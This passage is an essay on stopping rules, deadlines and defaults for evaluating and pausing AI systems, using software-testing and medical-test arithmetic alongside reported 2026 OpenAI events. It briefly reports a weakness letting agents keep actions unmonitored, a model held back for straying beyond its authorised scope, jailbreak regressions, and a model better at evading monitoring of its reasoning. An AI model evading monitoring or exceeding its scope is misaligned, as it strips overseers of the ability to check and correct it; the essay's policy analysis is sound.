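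The pause was short, but it was useful because the tests led to repairs. It is less clear whether it was long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce the restart until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

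A company that loses revenue during a pause is more likely to end it too soon than to let it run forever, and a vague condition for ending the pause makes that error hard to detect. An official who is blamed for approving a dangerous system but not for delaying a safe one has an incentive to delay too long. A published stopping rule would help with both problems.

A developer can also end an evaluation by replacing the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The delay for users was limited, but evidence about the old model could only partly settle whether to release the new one.

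### When to stop testing software

Software companies have long had to decide when to stop looking for faults and release a program. In one kind of model, they stop when another day of testing costs more than it saves. Suppose a program has 100 faults and testers find 5 percent of the remaining ones each day. A fault found after release costs 10 units more than one found before, and each day of delay costs 5 units. The first day of testing finds 5 faults and saves 50 units. After 45 days about 10 faults remain, and another day would find about half a fault, saving slightly less than the 5 units it costs.

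Other models use a target for the number of faults left. With a target of one, the company would test for 90 days, even though the second 45 days would cost 225 units and save only 90. With a target of zero, it would never release the program. A strict target makes more sense if failures are very harmful. If a fault found after release cost 100 units more, the first kind of model would also lead to 90 days of testing.

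The cost model is the better guide because it shows what a target implies about the harm from failures. Either model can mislead if the testers are poor at finding the most serious faults. Both also assume that testing and repair steadily reduce the number of faults, which may not hold for AI. thezvi quotes OpenAI as observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the GPT-6.2 models, meaning they had become easier to trick into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI adjusted the models in response. A developer that retrains a model to correct one fault has to check that the retraining hasn't introduced another.

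### Budgets, deadlines and defaults

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of tests, which need not reduce the benefit much. With the poor throat test, a physician could run at most three tests, stop as soon as two agree, and act on the majority result. She would run 2.5 tests per patient on average and gain 0.142 units per patient, compared with 0.154 under the best rule without a limit.

The limit should depend on the stakes. Ali and colleagues rate how independently an AI tool acts from 0 to 4 and how serious its mistakes could be from 1 to 4, then average the two ratings and round up. A tool that drafts credit memos for analysts to edit scores 1 and 3, so it gets the second of four levels of evaluation. The lowest level requires grading at least 100 items, such as sentences, and the highest adds simulated attacks, independent validation and monitoring in use. Their scale sets the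 minimum evaluation for each level, but a company could set a maximum in the same way.

A deadline works only if everyone knows what will happen when it passes. OpenAI's internal monitoring has a deadline with a default action, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When the system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This default makes sense because a short pause does little harm. Suppose pausing would avert 9 units of harm in a real incident and cause 0.1 units in a false alarm. Pausing is then right whenever the probability of a real incident is above 1.1 percent.

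For a release decision, the default should be the action that the evidence available at the deadline supports under the treatment threshold. Whoever sets the default must also consider who gains from delay. A developer can benefit by withholding evidence if systems are released automatically at the deadline, and an official can block a safe system by doing nothing if systems stay restricted.

Fixing the rule before the results arrive makes it harder to move the bounds afterwards. Ali and colleagues require companies to decide in advance which results will lead them to reject a tool, adopt it conditionally or use it widely. In the bank's pilot, the limit on unsupported statements in credit memos was 5 percent, and the best model's rate was 1.6 percent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets a default in advance, requiring safeguards before deployment. This rule prevents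 a premature release, but it doesn't end a long evaluation because it has no deadline.

Conditional release reduces the loss from waiting. In the earlier AI example, delaying a harmless system lost 0.3 units. If limited access provided four-fifths of the benefit during the evaluation without adding harm, the loss would fall to 0.06, and the middle zone would widen from 4.7–40 percent to 1.9–48 percent. The developer could then justify a longer evaluation. The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the promised evidence arrives, or the developer will have little reason to finish. The threat of expiry has to be credible, which was the difficulty NICE had with manufacturers.

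A budget with a default is the most widely useful of these remedies, because it limits testing even when the results are inconclusive. Short deadlines are much better suited to frequent decisions that are easy to reverse, such as pausing an agent, than to publishing a model's weights.

### When waiting is right

A deadline can also force a decision just before much better evidence becomes available. Suppose the physician has the poor throat test today but could get the good swab tomorrow. The best use of the poor test gains 0.15 units and the swab gains 0.67, so she should wait unless the delay would lose more than the difference, 0.52 units.

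Evidence about AI systems can improve within weeks. OpenAI took less than four weeks to confirm its suspicion that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability. A developer forced to make a permanent decision on the first day would not have had that evidence.

The argument for waiting needs a forecast of what new evidence will arrive and when. A developer that expects a better evaluation next month can name it, give the date, and estimate how likely its result is to change the decision. It should wait only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the loss from a month's delay. Without such an estimate, the same argument would justify waiting every month.

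The evidence may also get worse while a developer waits. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If each new model is harder to monitor than the last, a developer that postpones a decision until the next version may have less reliable evidence when it decides.
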